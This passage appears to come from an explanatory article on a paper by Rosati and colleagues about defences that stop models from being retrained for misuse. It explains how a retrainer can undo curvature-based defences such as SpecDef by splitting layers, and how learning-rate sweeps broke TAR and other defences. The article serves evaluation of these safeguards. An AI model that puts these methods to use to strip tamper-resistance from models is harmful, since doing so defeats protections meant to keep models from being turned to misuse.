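The retrainer can also reverse it. In the two-weight network, they can multiply the weights together to get 6 and split this into any two factors. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that someone could merge SpecDef's paired layers in the same way, and prove a more general result for versions that hide the change better. Under common assumptions about the inputs and activation functions, the only way for an owner to raise the curvature without limit is to change the singular values of the weight matrices. A retrainer who knows this can replace each layer with several that together compute the same function. For example, a layer whose largest singular value is 10,000 can be replaced by two layers whose largest singular values are 100, or by four whose largest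 are 10. This makes fast training possible again, and the network grows only in proportion to the number of layers that replace each original one.

Rosati and colleagues retrained language models with a range of earlier defences at several learning rates, and every defence failed at one or more of them. TAR, for instance, held for 510 steps at the lowest rate but failed after about 66 steps when the rate was ten times higher. Most of the experiments use language models, the rest use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and none uses a small classifier.

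### How much of this applies to small classifiers

The argument about curvature also applies to convolutional networks. For a small classifier, the reversal takes little work because there are few layers to split. A retrainer with the resources to train from scratch may not need the reversal at all, and neither the paper nor the four conditions cover that case.

Their theorem concerns changes that keep the network's outputs the same and slow all later learning. It doesn't directly cover the condition-number method or BECON, which change the network's behaviour to slow some tasks more than others. But the condition-number method is vulnerable to rescaled features, and BECON is vulnerable to longer or faster retraining.

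The finding about learning rates is the easiest to carry over and to act on. If a run takes about as long as Jordan's 3.29 seconds, a retrainer can try twenty learning rates in little more than a minute and keep the best result. Before release, an owner can run the same sweep with optimisers including plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam, and report the shortest relearn time.
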